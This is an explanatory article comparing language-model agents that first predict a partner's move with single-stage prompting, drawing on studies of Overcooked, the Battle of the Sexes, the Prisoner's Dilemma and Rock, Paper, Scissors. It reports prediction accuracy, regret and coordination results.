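# Language-model agents that predict a partner's action before choosing their own, compared with single-stage prompting

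## What it means to predict a partner before acting

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses the actions. The program describes the situation in text, the model replies with an action, and the program carries it out. When a second agent shares the task, the best action often depends on what that partner, human or machine, is about to do. Some researchers therefore build two-stage agents, in which the model first writes a prediction of the partner's next action and then chooses its own. Single-stage prompting asks only for the agent's own action. Predicting a partner's action is one use of theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe, want or intend, and so to predict what they will do.

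Two cooks in a small kitchen each hold an onion. The pot is empty, and only one square of floor gives access to it. *ProAgent* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses this state to show how a program can describe a game to a language model. If both cooks step towards the pot, neither arrives, because under the rules in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) two players who try to enter the same square both fail to move. If both wait, the pot stays empty. One has to go while the other holds back, and the rules don't determine which. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) records this situation in games between language-model agents. A partner that ignored the other cook's next move collided with the other cook on the way to the pot, while one that forecast the move stayed where it was.

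The kitchen comes from Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game that Carroll, Shah and colleagues adapted from a commercial video game in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Two players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and deliver it, which earns the team 20 points. At each step, a player can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of it. The five standard layouts pose different coordination problems. In Cramped Room, players collide. In Forced Coordination, neither player can finish a dish alone. In Counter Circuit, players do better by passing onions across a counter than by carrying them around it. Researchers still report results on these layouts, as in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026).

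Carroll and colleagues built the game to expose a weakness in agents trained with copies of themselves, which scored very well with those copies but far worse with a program that imitated human players. Zero-shot coordination means working with a partner the agent has never played with, without agreeing on conventions beforehand. Language models are attractive for this because they need no training on the game. The model usually selects a skill, meaning a named multi-step action such as fetching an onion, and a simpler program works out the path. The agent can then predict the partner's next skill instead of its next step, which is a coarser and often easier prediction.

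### The two designs

Write *i* for the agent and *j* for its partner. Single-stage prompting draws the agent's action a_i from the model, given the current state and the history of play:

`a_i ~ LLM(state, history)`

*LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates* (2025) includes a simple single-stage prompt for a stag hunt, a game in which two players can catch a stag only by hunting it together. Doing so earns 5 points, while catching a hare earns 1. The prompt gives each player's distance from the stag and from the nearest hare, and requires the model to choose a target in exactly one word. The model could use the partner's distances to predict the partner's choice, but the one-word limit keeps it from writing out that prediction before answering.

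The two-stage form adds a line. The model first produces a prediction b_j of the partner's action, then chooses its own with that prediction in view:

`b_j ~ LLM(state, history)`

`a_i ~ LLM(state, history, b_j)`

Ideally, the agent then chooses a best response, the action with the highest payoff if the partner acts as predicted. If the agent predicts a set of probabilities instead of a single action, the best response is the action with the highest average payoff under those probabilities. The design doesn't guarantee this choice, because the prediction is just more text in the model's input, which the model may follow, misread or ignore.

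### Four ways to build it

Researchers tend to use the term "theory of mind prompting" for several different setups. These differ in how the surrounding code calls the model, which affects what an experiment can show. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) refers to this code as the harness.

In free reasoning, the loosest arrangement, the model writes some thoughts and then an action, and it may or may not mention the partner. This still counts as single-stage prompting because the prompt does not require a prediction. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example from a simulated home, where a robot and a simulated human, each with its own language model, tidy up together. The baseline prompt calls for a line of reasoning followed by one action. It also includes a warning that another agent is working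 on the same task and may already have picked up the relevant objects, so even the baseline model has some information about its partner.

A single call with ordered fields goes further. In the prediction version of the same household prompt, the model must fill in its reasoning, then the other agent's predicted next action, then its own next action. The order matters because a language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token can depend only on what precedes it, so a prediction written after the action could not have influenced it. Even in the right order, the steps are not fully separate, because the model can choose its action while reasoning, before it fills in the prediction field. In the sample output that Szlatincsán and colleagues print, the model starts its reasoning by guessing that the partner will search the living room and choosing the kitchen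 for itself, and then fills in the prediction and action fields.

Using two calls separates the forecast from the action more clearly than using one. The first call returns a forecast of the partner's action, and the second receives the state and that forecast and returns the agent's own action. Mu and colleagues build their agents this way. The harness can inspect, score or replace the forecast before the agent acts, but this design requires more calls and takes longer.

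In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) split the work into even smaller steps. A person and a robot arm build one structure from nine coloured pieces, and each sees only a private, flat picture of the target from its own side. For each picture the person might have, one language-model step generates the moves that person would plausibly make. Another step compares those moves with what the person did. This gives a probability for each candidate picture, which later steps use to plan the robot's move.

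The researchers used an ablation to measure what this forecasting contributes. An ablation removes one component of a system and compares the scores. Five graduate students worked with the full system, a version without the forecasting module, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). The full system needed fewer steps and earned higher trust ratings than either alternative, but with five participants this was a pilot study. Removing the module also removes several model calls, so the comparison cannot separate the value of the forecast from the value of extra thinking.

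The predictor need not be a language model. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) uses a small statistical module that calculates how likely the partner's visible moves would be under each skill in a fixed list, then updates the probability of each skill. A language model plans with those probabilities in its prompt. This is strictly only half of a two-stage agent, because the language model makes the choice but not the forecast. It belongs in the comparison because acting on a prediction is the same problem in both cases.

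### Why a forecast adds no information

Suppose the same model makes the forecast from the same state and history that it will use to choose the action. The forecast is then a rearrangement of material already in the prompt, plus some randomness from sampling. Nothing new about the partner has come in from outside. In symbols, with a_j for what the partner really does:

`P(a_j | state, history, b_j) = P(a_j | state, history)`

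A perfect reasoner that knew the state and history would learn nothing more from the prediction b_j and would choose equally well without it. This is an instance of the data processing inequality, the rule that processing data cannot make it more informative about something else.

The argument fails if the forecasting stage receives something extra. Goel and colleagues' module includes a model of how a player moves when carrying out each skill. In the household study, the prediction prompt also lists the partner's available actions, which the baseline prompt omits. Szlatincsán and colleagues acknowledge that part of any effect could come from that list or from the longer prompt.

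The rule is looser for language models because they are not perfect reasoners. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted messages in code. In the mathematical sense, the messages already contain the opponent's plans, but they are useless until somebody decrypts them. Computation can therefore create usable information even when it creates no information in the strict sense. A written forecast might do something similar for a language model in two ways.

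One effect of predicting first is extra computation. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, runs a fixed number of layers for each token it writes. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed that writing intermediate tokens before the answer extends what such a network can compute, and that the size of the gain depends heavily on the number of tokens. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) adds evidence from two synthetic tasks that these tokens store intermediate values, much as variables do in a program. A prediction such as "the partner will take the pot" could naturally be one of these values.

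Predicting a partner's action gives the model extra tokens before it chooses its own, as any written reasoning would. Extra tokens can help even when they are meaningless. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), strings of filler dots matched written reasoning on certain tasks. So when a two-stage agent outperforms a prompt that allows only one word, the improvement may have nothing to do with the partner. Testing whether the prediction itself helps requires a comparison with the same model reasoning freely at similar length, which few experiments include.

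The other possibility is that the instruction to predict directs the model's attention to its partner. A model with room to think may think only about onions and plates and never consider the other cook. In the household study, without an instruction to predict, the models' reasoning mentioned the partner in 10% to 53% of decisions, depending on the model, its role and what it could observe. A prompt could therefore redirect attention in many decisions. However, the study counted phrases such as "other agent" and did not assess the quality of the reasoning about the partner.

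Some evidence suggests that prompting a model to think about its partner first changes how it plays, not just what it writes. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) fits mathematical models of learning to the moves of language models in a repeated game against an employer. With social chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model reason about the other player first, learning rules that track the opponent's behaviour fit best, though tracking a partner does not necessarily mean earning more. With ordinary prompting, a rule that learns from rewards fit DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 best but generally reproduced their play poorly, and no learning rule fit Gemini better than a fixed random mix of moves.

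There is less evidence on earnings. In *LLM-Coordination*, Agashe, Fan and colleagues (2023) added a partner-reasoning step to agents in a game where two players flee an adversary through a set of rooms. GPT-4-turbo succeeded in 83% of games with the step and 50% without it. Each condition had only six games, three from each of two starting positions, so the difference was five escapes against three. In a companion pursuit game, the agents succeeded every time with or without the step, but the step cut the average from 4.75 turns to 3.5. The researchers left the step out of Overcooked, citing the delay, the cost and marginal benefits.

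If a forecast adds no information, a single-stage prompt could in principle do as well. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) come closest to testing this directly. They gave three open models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B) prompts that allowed only an action in reply, and trained simple classifiers to read the models' internal activity at the moment of choice. In four of five tests, the classifiers' estimates of hidden facts, such as the opponent's strategy, were more accurate than the models' own stated estimates. In repeated two-choice games, a best response to the classifiers' estimates would have raised the payoff about 95% of the time, so the models in effect had the forecast but did not use it well.

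The researchers then wrote the internal estimate into the prompt. This favored the two-stage design, since the estimate was usually better than one the model would have stated itself. The models' choices shifted considerably, but their payoffs did not consistently rise. The main obstacle, at least for these models, was turning a forecast into a good action, and including the forecast in the prompt did not remove it. A newer model, GPT-5.4 mini, largely closed the gap between belief and action in two-choice games, but the gap reopened when the researchers added a third choice.

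### How accurate a forecast has to be

Even an agent that always acts on its forecast gains only if the forecast is right often enough. Suppose matching the partner's choice pays 5, missing it pays 0, and a third, safe action pays 3 whatever the partner does. If the forecast is right with probability p, acting on it earns 5p on average, which beats the safe action only when p is above 0.6. An agent whose forecasts are right 55% of the time, better than a coin toss, would average 2.75 by acting on them, less than it would get from the safe action.

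The threshold moves with the safe payoff. At 1 point the forecast needs to be right only 20% of the time, at 2 points 40%, and at 4 points 80%. The stag hunt above sits at the easy end: if hunting the stag alone pays nothing, a 1-point hare is worth giving up for any forecast of cooperation that is right more than one time in five. In general, acting on the forecast pays when

`p > (safe − miss) / (match − miss)`

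so a costlier mistake raises the bar as well. If a miss in the original game loses 5 points instead of paying nothing, the threshold climbs from 60% to 80%.

In a real experiment, the fallback is usually whatever the single-stage agent would have done, rather than a fixed safe action, and that agent may already be good. If it averages 4 points in this game by reacting sensibly to what it sees, a two-stage agent that always follows its forecast must be right more than 80% of the time to do better. A two-stage agent can therefore predict its partner fairly accurately and still score lower than the single-stage agent.

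The agent's confidence in its prediction also matters, but a prompt that asks for only one predicted action leaves it out. Suppose the forecast is right 90% of the time in half of all situations and 50% of the time in the other half. Following the forecast every time earns 3.5 points on average, while following it only in the 90% situations and playing safe in the rest earns 3.75. An agent can choose this way only if it can tell which kind of situation it is in, which is one reason to give the planner probabilities instead of a single guess.

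An agent that relies on a prediction of its partner can do badly when the prediction is wrong. Carroll and colleagues showed this in the cooking game Overcooked before language models were used to play it. They tested a planning program that chose its moves on the assumption that a given model of its human partner was exactly right. The program did well when the model was correct but could do much worse when the model was imperfect, because the agents got stuck.

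## GPT-4 in the Battle of the Sexes: asking for a prediction before a move

In the Battle of the Sexes, a couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. Each would rather go to the less appealing event together than to their favourite alone. The game is one of the simplest ways to compare asking a language model for a move with first asking it to predict its partner's move. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues made that comparison with GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced several times. In their 2023 preprint, language models played against each other and against simple scripts, and the 2025 journal version added human players.

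These are the payoffs in each round, with GPT-4's points first:

| | Partner picks Football | Partner picks Ballet |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 picks Football | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| GPT-4 picks Ballet | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

Both players chose simultaneously in each of ten rounds. The prompt gave the rules in words, including the number of rounds, and listed what each player had chosen and won so far. It called the events Option J and Option F so that the model could not rely on associations with their names. The researchers set the temperature to 0, which makes a model give its most probable answer. They asked for a single token, so the model could not write out its reasoning.

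### A correct forecast that GPT-4 did not use

People who play this game repeatedly often end up taking turns, so the researchers wrote a script that alternates between the two events, starting with the other player's favourite. GPT-4, playing the role that prefers Football, chose Football in all ten rounds and so picked the same event as its partner in only five.

Staying with Football is more reasonable than it looks. If the partner picks Ballet with probability p, GPT-4 gets an average of 7p points from Ballet and 10(1 − p) from Football, so switching is better only when p is above 10/17, or about 59%. Against a partner who tossed a coin, GPT-4 would be right to stay with Football, which would average 5 points a round against 3.5 for Ballet. An alternating partner who starts with Football has never chosen Ballet more than half the time, so a player who only counted past choices would stay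 with Football too. To predict the alternation, the player has to consider the order of those choices.

Akata and colleagues tested whether the wording of the prompt explained GPT-4's failure to alternate. They shuffled the options, changed the letters, replaced points with dollars or coins, and recast the game as a cooking competition and as a joint project. GPT-4 still didn't alternate. When they gradually shifted the payoffs from favouring one event to favouring the other, it consistently chose whichever event gave it the higher payoff.

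GPT-4 was then asked, still as a player, which option the other player would choose next. Its predictions followed the alternation correctly from round 5 onwards. When the same history was presented as a game between two other players, it predicted correctly from round 3. GPT-4 could therefore predict the other player's choices, at least when asked, but its own moves did not reflect this ability.

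### Asking for the prediction first

The remedy, which Akata and colleagues call social chain-of-thought prompting, is to ask for the prediction first and the move second. The prediction adds nothing to the history already in the prompt, but GPT-4 began to alternate with its partner. The published rates (a match in 80% of rounds, Football in 70%) and the point at which play changed are enough to reconstruct the game:

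| Round | Partner | GPT-4, move only | Points | GPT-4, prediction first | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Football | Football | 10 | Football | 10 |
| 2 | Ballet | Football | 0 | Football | 0 |
| 3 | Football | Football | 10 | Football | 10 |
| 4 | Ballet | Football | 0 | Football | 0 |
| 5 | Football | Football | 10 | Football | 10 |
| 6 | Ballet | Football | 0 | Ballet | 7 |
| 7 | Football | Football | 10 | Football | 10 |
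| 8 | Ballet | Football | 0 | Ballet | 7 |
| 9 | Football | Football | 10 | Football | 10 |
| 10 | Ballet | Football | 0 | Ballet | 7 |
| Total | | | 50 | | 71 |

The preprint places the change in round 6 and the journal version places it in round 5. Both fit this sequence, because every choice matches from round 5 and round 6 is the first in which GPT-4 does anything different. The partner gains more than GPT-4, going from 35 points to 65. A player who matched the script from the start would earn 85 points, and one who predicted correctly from round 3, as GPT-4 did when observing, would earn 78.

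The effect is clearer against partners that always make the same choice. Against a partner that always chose Ballet, GPT-4 without the prediction step chose Football, its preferred option, for four rounds before switching to Ballet, and earned 42 points. With the step, it switched after one round and earned 63. In the other role, GPT-4 prefers Ballet, and it faced a partner that always chose Football. It never chose Football without the prediction step and earned nothing, but with the step it chose Football in every round and earned 70 points.

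Asking for a prediction first also makes GPT-4 easy to exploit. When the prompted version was the player who prefers Ballet and its partner was an unprompted GPT-4, both chose Football in all ten rounds. The unprompted model scored 100 points and the prompted one scored 70. The best response to a partner who always chooses Football is to choose Football too, and predicting only the current round gives the model no reason to hold out for Ballet in the hope that its partner will switch later.

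In one published pairing, with the alternating script in the Football-preferring seat and GPT-4 in the other, the prediction step lowered coordination from 50% to 30%. A player who predicts correctly in this game and acts on the prediction always matches the partner, so in each of the seven rounds without coordination GPT-4 must have either predicted wrongly or not acted on a correct prediction. It may have expected the partner to repeat its last move, which an alternating partner never does. The success in the table above therefore depended on which seat GPT-4 occupied.

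### People as partners

The journal version tests the prompt with partners who can adapt. Akata and colleagues recruited 195 people through the online research platform Prolific and randomly assigned each to play with GPT-4, either with or without the prediction step. Everyone played ten rounds of the Battle of the Sexes and ten of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player can cooperate or defect. The order of the games varied between participants. They were told that their partner might be a person or a machine, though it was always GPT-4, and after each game they guessed which it had been.

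In the Battle of the Sexes, people coordinated more often and scored higher with the version of GPT-4 that predicted their move before choosing its own. The Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a difference and no difference, were about 13 in favour of a difference in coordination and about 81 in favour of a difference in participants' scores. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, joint cooperation rose slightly (Bayes factor 6.5), but the data favoured no difference in scores by about five to one. Participants were also more likely to take the predicting version for a human (Bayes factor 17.6). That may be because it took turns as people do, though the experiment did not isolate the reason.

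The scores in this comparison are the human players', not GPT-4's. In the Battle of the Sexes, each match gives the pair 17 points and each miss gives them nothing, so better coordination raises their combined total, but it may not raise GPT-4's own score. Suppose GPT-4 always picks Football and the person goes along in seven rounds out of ten. GPT-4 scores 70 and the person 49. If they instead take turns and match in eight rounds, split evenly between the two options, each scores 68, so the person gains 19 points and GPT-4 loses 2. Someone building an assistant would probably be very happy with that trade, but it is not the same as winning more points for the agent.

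### How far the result reaches

The contest with the alternating script is weak evidence by itself. It covers one model and a game with two choices, and the published rates are all multiples of ten, which is consistent with a single ten-round game per pairing. At temperature 0, replaying a game would mostly produce the same moves. The comparison also lacks a condition in which GPT-4 reasons freely before moving. The human experiment has a much larger sample and a much wider variety of partners, but it lacks that condition too.

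Other models had less difficulty than GPT-4. *FAIRGAME* (2025) ran repeated Battle of the Sexes games without a prediction step. By the final rounds, Claude 3.5 coordinated almost perfectly, GPT-4o coordinated moderately well, and Llama 3.1 405B was still largely uncoordinated. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026), copies of Qwen 3.5-27B played each other for at least 200 rounds. In rounds 190 to 200 they chose the same event every time, both with social chain-of-thought and with a direct prompt that switched reasoning off, so the prediction step could not have improved coordination in those rounds. However, a copy of the same model is an easier partner than a script that keeps changing its choice.

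Kang also set a harder task, in which the prompt described a particular cooperative pattern for the two players to maintain. The score was 0% with either prompt. A method that guessed the partner's whole strategy and simulated future rounds scored 100% in the Battle of the Sexes. Kang argues that predicting the partner's next move and responding to it considers only the current round, while many cooperative patterns last only because they bring points in later rounds. Looking one move ahead was enough for GPT-4 to follow a partner who was already taking turns. But starting to take turns with a partner who isn't doing so requires giving up points now, which a one-round best response never does.

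A larger test of the same prompt raises a different doubt. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* used the employer game, in which the model plays an employee who chooses to work or shirk over 150 rounds while a program adapts to those choices. Average payoffs rose for all three models that tried both prompts:

| Model | Move only | Prediction first | Accuracy of predictions |
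|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Below chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | No different from chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Above chance |

Two of the three models earned more without predicting better than a coin toss. Their choices suggest that they gained by becoming less repetitive, which helps a good deal against an opponent that tracks them. With the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek chose to work in about 1% of rounds and GPT-4.1 in about 5%, which such an opponent could easily exploit. With the prediction step, those figures rose to 40% and 47%. A prompt can cause this change whether or not the forecasts are right.

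GPT-4 was repetitive too, but repetition doesn't explain its results with the alternating partner well. Starting in round 5, it matched the partner six times in a row, which would happen by chance once in 64 attempts. The prediction probably helped there, but a higher score isn't enough to infer that it helped everywhere.

In the same study, GPT-5 earned about as much as the human participants in the employer game, without being told to make a prediction first. GPT-5 reasons before answering by default, and the researchers did not test it with the prediction prompt.

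### When predicting leads to less cooperation

Predicting the partner's move is useful in the Battle of the Sexes because a player's best move depends on it. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is the best move whatever the partner does. With the common payoffs, a defector gets 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) includes an example in which Gemini, reasoning freely, plays against a partner that alternates. Gemini works out the pattern, correctly predicts that the partner will defect, and defects. It then notes that defecting would score higher even if the prediction were wrong, so the prediction made no difference to its choice.

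Predictions can still matter over several rounds, because a move in one round may change what the partner does later. Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 never cooperated again after a partner's single defection. When they told it that the partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in every round, which was the highest-scoring reply to a partner who would never retaliate. When they told it instead that players sometimes make mistakes, it resumed cooperating.

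Gunal, Lin and Bouneffouf, in *Theory of Mind in Prisoner's Dilemma with Small LLMs*, a 2025 workshop paper, tried theory-of-mind prompting on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models played ten-round games against scripts that always cooperated, always defected, retaliated or chose at random, and the three smallest also played one another. The paper's summary is that the prompt can sharply reduce cooperation in the LLaMA and Falcon families. The detailed results confine the sharp falls to the smallest models:

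| Model | Cooperation, ordinary prompt | Cooperation, prediction prompt | Points, ordinary prompt | Points, prediction prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3B | 35.9% | 7.8% | 2,421 | 2,210 |
| Falcon 3B | 90.3% | 0.0% | 2,081 | 2,228 |
| Qwen 3B | 66.2% | 48.5% | 2,555 | 2,058 |
| LLaMA 8B | 57.7% | 54.3% | 862 | 889 |
| Falcon 7B | 51.4% | 57.4% | 882 | 875 |
| Qwen 7B | 68.9% | 73.7% | 841 | 686 |

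Unlike in social chain-of-thought, the models had to list their own action first and the predicted action second, without reasoning. They therefore wrote the prediction too late for it to affect the action, so they were not strictly two-stage agents. The change in their play came from the request itself, perhaps because it mentioned an opponent or used a new answer format.

Whether less cooperation is worse play depends on the partner. Over ten rounds with these payoffs, the two simplest policies earn:

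| Partner | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 30 | 50 |
| Always defects | 0 | 10 |
| Tosses a coin | 15 (average) | 30 (average) |
| Copies the other player's last move, starting with cooperation | 30 | 14 |
| Cooperates until the first defection, then always defects | 30 | 14 |

Gunal and colleagues' tournament had seven scripted partners, five of which did not respond to anything. Cooperation is the better policy only against the two that respond to it, so a tournament of this kind rewards a lot of defection.

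The small models' points are hard to interpret because their opponents changed as well. The script that always defects behaved identically in both tournaments, yet its total fell from 2,564 to 2,172 because it met fewer cooperators to exploit. LLaMA 3B lost 211 points, about half as many as that script, and rose from fourth place to third. Falcon 3B rose from eighth to second out of ten. Judged by rank, cooperating less was hardly a mistake for these two models, but it hurt the group as a whole, whose combined points fell by 13.5%.

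LLaMA 3B still seems to have defected for a poor reason. It predicted defection 97% of the time and was right in 68% of rounds. After a round of mutual cooperation, it cooperated again only 29% of the time, down from 79%, and so gave up the most valuable relationships available.

The 7B and 8B models faced only the scripts, so their before-and-after scores are easier to compare. LLaMA 8B cooperated slightly less and scored 3% higher. It kept cooperating with partners who did the same and stopped as soon as one defected. Qwen 7B cooperated more and scored 18% lower, largely because it cooperated 95% of the time after a partner had just exploited it, compared with 59% under the ordinary prompt. Too much cooperation also caused the clearest loss in the larger models' tournament. Qwen 3B predicted its opponents more accurately than any other model in the study, at 81%, but still dropped from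 third place to sixth.

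## Rock, Paper, Scissors: correct predictions that do not change the move

A player can beat someone who always plays Rock by noticing the habit and playing Paper. *Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025), which argues that most theory-of-mind tests for language models are broken, tested several open models in 100-round games against a partner that always played Rock, always played Paper or always played Scissors. A win earned 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The models could predict the partner's next move almost perfectly, but many still chose the three moves about equally often.

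After fifty identical rounds, playing an even random mix protects against very little and gives up nearly all of the 100 points available. There is still a case for it, because the prompt doesn't guarantee that the partner will keep playing Rock, and nobody can exploit an even mix, which averages 0 points against any opponent. The mix is also the game's Nash equilibrium, meaning that if both players use it, neither can gain by switching.

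### Literal and functional theory of mind

Riemer and colleagues call the ability to predict what others will do literal theory of mind, and the ability to adapt to them functional theory of mind. Tests designed for people usually measure only prediction, because a person who expects Rock will reliably play Paper. Riemer and colleagues argue that a language model might not.

They measure adaptation by regret, the payoff lost by comparison with the best possible play against the same partner. Over T rounds, with r\*_t for the points that the best play earns in round t and r_t for the model's own points, the actual regret per round is

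`actual regret = (1/T) × Σ (r*_t − r_t)`

They also calculate the regret of a simple program that knows the payoffs, takes the model's predictions as correct and plays the best response to them. With q_t for the program's points,

`attainable regret = (1/T) × Σ (r*_t − q_t)`

This second figure, the attainable regret, is the regret a two-stage agent would have if it always chose the best move given its predictions. Any actual regret above that comes from choosing worse moves than the predictions allow.

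In Rock, Paper, Scissors, attainable regret depends almost entirely on how often the predictions are right. Suppose the partner always plays Rock. If the model wrongly predicts Paper, the program plays Scissors and loses, which is 2 points worse than winning. If the model wrongly predicts Scissors, the program plays Rock and ties, which is 1 point worse. When the two mistakes are equally common, a wrong prediction lowers the score by 1.5 points on average. LLaMA-2 70B Chat, a 2023 model from Meta, was wrong 7.9% of the time, which gives an attainable regret of 0.119 points per round, the same as the reported figure.

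| Player | Correct predictions | Actual regret | Attainable regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.857 | 0.119 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| Falcon 40B | 96.2% | 0.973 | 0.056 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| Tabular learner | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |

Random play has a regret of 1. Over 100 rounds, LLaMA-2 70B Chat scored about 14 points, a program following its predictions would have scored about 88, and the tabular learner scored about 92. The tabular learner is a classic reinforcement-learning program that keeps a table of how well each move has worked. It starts with high estimates for untried moves, so it tests them and then settles on the best one. Unlike the language models, it doesn't receive the payoffs in advance.

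The prediction scores are high partly because the question was easy. The researchers wrote the history as a list of sentences, left the last one unfinished just before the partner's move, and compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible next words. After fifty sentences ending in Rock, almost any language model will continue the pattern. When they instead asked an ordinary question and required a formatted answer, accuracy fell to 50.5% for LLaMA-2 70B Chat and 59.6% for Mixtral. Even these less accurate predictions would have supported better play. When Mixtral chose its moves in the same question-and-answer format, its regret was 0.881, compared with an attainable 0.606.

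Riemer and colleagues measure theory of mind by results alone, and the tabular learner does well on their measure without representing what its partner believes or wants. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) uses a more demanding definition of functional theory of mind, under which an agent's behaviour must be consistent with modelling what others know and want, updating those models and using them to decide. For someone choosing between prompts, the payoff is probably the more useful test.

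### Supplying the prediction before the move

An obvious remedy is to include the prediction in the prompt when the model chooses, as social chain-of-thought did for GPT-4. Riemer and colleagues did this with two calls to the same model. The second prompt contains the rules, the history, a statement that the model predicts the other player will choose, say, Option J, and a question about which option is best for the model itself. The model replies with an option and no reasoning.

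Social QA and Social LM get the prediction in different ways. In Social QA, the model answers a question about the partner's move in a fixed format, and the code repeats the question if the answer doesn't fit the format. In Social LM, the code uses the unfinished-sentence method. It lists the partner's move first in each round because the model has not yet chosen its own move for the current round.

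Mistral Large 2, the strongest conventional model they tested, did better with Social QA than with a plain prompt in all three games. The Battle of the Sexes has the same payoffs as in GPT-4's games, and every partner here makes one fixed choice:

| Game | Prompt | Correct predictions | Actual regret | Attainable regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock, Paper, Scissors | Plain | 91.1% | 0.181 | 0.133 |
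| | Social QA | 94.6% | 0.126 | 0.081 |
| Battle of the Sexes | Plain | 93.5% | 1.955 | 0.575 |
| | Social QA | 95.0% | 1.724 | 0.420 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Plain | 90.4% | 0.688 | 0.270 |
| | Social QA | 91.2% | 0.585 | 0.243 |

The prediction step cut actual regret by 30% in Rock, Paper, Scissors, 12% in the Battle of the Sexes and 15% in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It narrowed the gap between actual and attainable regret much less. In Rock, Paper, Scissors the gap was 0.048 with the plain prompt and 0.045 with Social QA, so play improved about as much as the better predictions would explain. In the Battle of the Sexes the gap shrank only from 1.38 to 1.30.

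Because the games have different stakes, regret is easier to compare as a share of what the best play earns. If the fixed partners are equally common, the best play earns 1 point a round in Rock, Paper, Scissors, 8.5 in the Battle of the Sexes and 7.5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With Social QA, Mistral Large 2 lost 13% of that amount in Rock, Paper, Scissors, 20% in the Battle of the Sexes and 8% in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It would have lost only 5% in the Battle of the Sexes if it had always chosen the best response to its own predictions.

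The attainable figure for the Prisoner's Dilemma is harder to interpret. Defecting is the best reply to any fixed partner, so a player who always defected would have had no regret, and a wrong prediction shouldn't add any. The program's regret may be above zero because it maximises an estimate of long-run value.

Another prompt worked better without asking for a prediction. The model first summarised the rules and history, then received only the summary and reasoned freely before choosing. With this method, Mistral Large 2's regret was practically the same as with Social QA in Rock, Paper, Scissors (0.127), but much lower in the Battle of the Sexes (0.498) and the Prisoner's Dilemma (0.385). Because this method also takes two calls, it is a fairer comparison for the two-stage design than a bare request for a move.

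Results for the other models were mixed. With LLaMA-3 70B, Social QA reduced regret in Rock, Paper, Scissors (0.444 to 0.256) and the Prisoner's Dilemma (0.996 to 0.550) but raised it in the Battle of the Sexes (1.391 to 1.613). Social LM's predictions in that game were more accurate (88.9% against 85.1%), but regret rose to 3.437. Riemer and colleagues describe the prediction step as consistently helpful for Mixtral, which is mostly true compared with the question-and-answer prompt. But Mixtral did at least as well in all three games when the code read the model's move from next-word probabilities, with no prediction step.

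### Telling the model what its partner will do

Riemer and colleagues told LLaMA-3 70B the partner's actual next move, so the model had no reason to discount it as a prediction that might be wrong. A player who knows that move and the payoffs can have zero regret against a fixed partner.

| Information in the prompt | Rock, Paper, Scissors | Battle of the Sexes | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
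| Payoffs and history only | 0.444 | 1.391 | 0.996 |
| Partner's actual move added | 0.238 | 1.343 | 0.839 |
| Actual move, with an instruction to maximise points | 0.153 | 0.785 | 0.767 |
| The same instruction, payoffs removed | 0.103 | 0.883 | 0.241 |
| Actual move, history removed | 1.275 | 2.060 | 0.206 |
| Tabular learner, for comparison | 0.083 | 0.211 | 0.086 |

In Rock, Paper, Scissors, LLaMA-3 had a regret of 1.275, worse than random play, even though it was given the full payoffs and the partner's actual move. The prompt used neutral letters for the moves, so the model couldn't rely on knowing that paper beats rock. It had to look through nine listed outcomes, find the three with the partner's letter and pick the one with its highest payoff. When the model was given the history but no payoffs, regret fell to 0.103. This suggests that LLaMA-3 mostly repeated moves that had already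 won and seldom worked out the best reply.

If so, a prediction helps little because using it requires a calculation that the model does badly or skips. Riemer and colleagues attribute much of the trouble to reasoning over long prompts. The Prisoner's Dilemma results fit this explanation, since LLaMA-3 did much better when the prompt included either the payoffs or the history than when it included both. But in the other two games, the short prompt, which omits the history, produced the worst play.

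### Partners that react

Fixed partners are the easiest to predict. Riemer and colleagues also used partners that respond to the model's previous move. The partner copies that move in the Battle of the Sexes and the Prisoner's Dilemma, and plays the move that would have beaten it in Rock, Paper, Scissors. A model that has just played Rock should therefore expect Paper and play Scissors, then expect Rock and play Paper. It can win every round by continuing this cycle.

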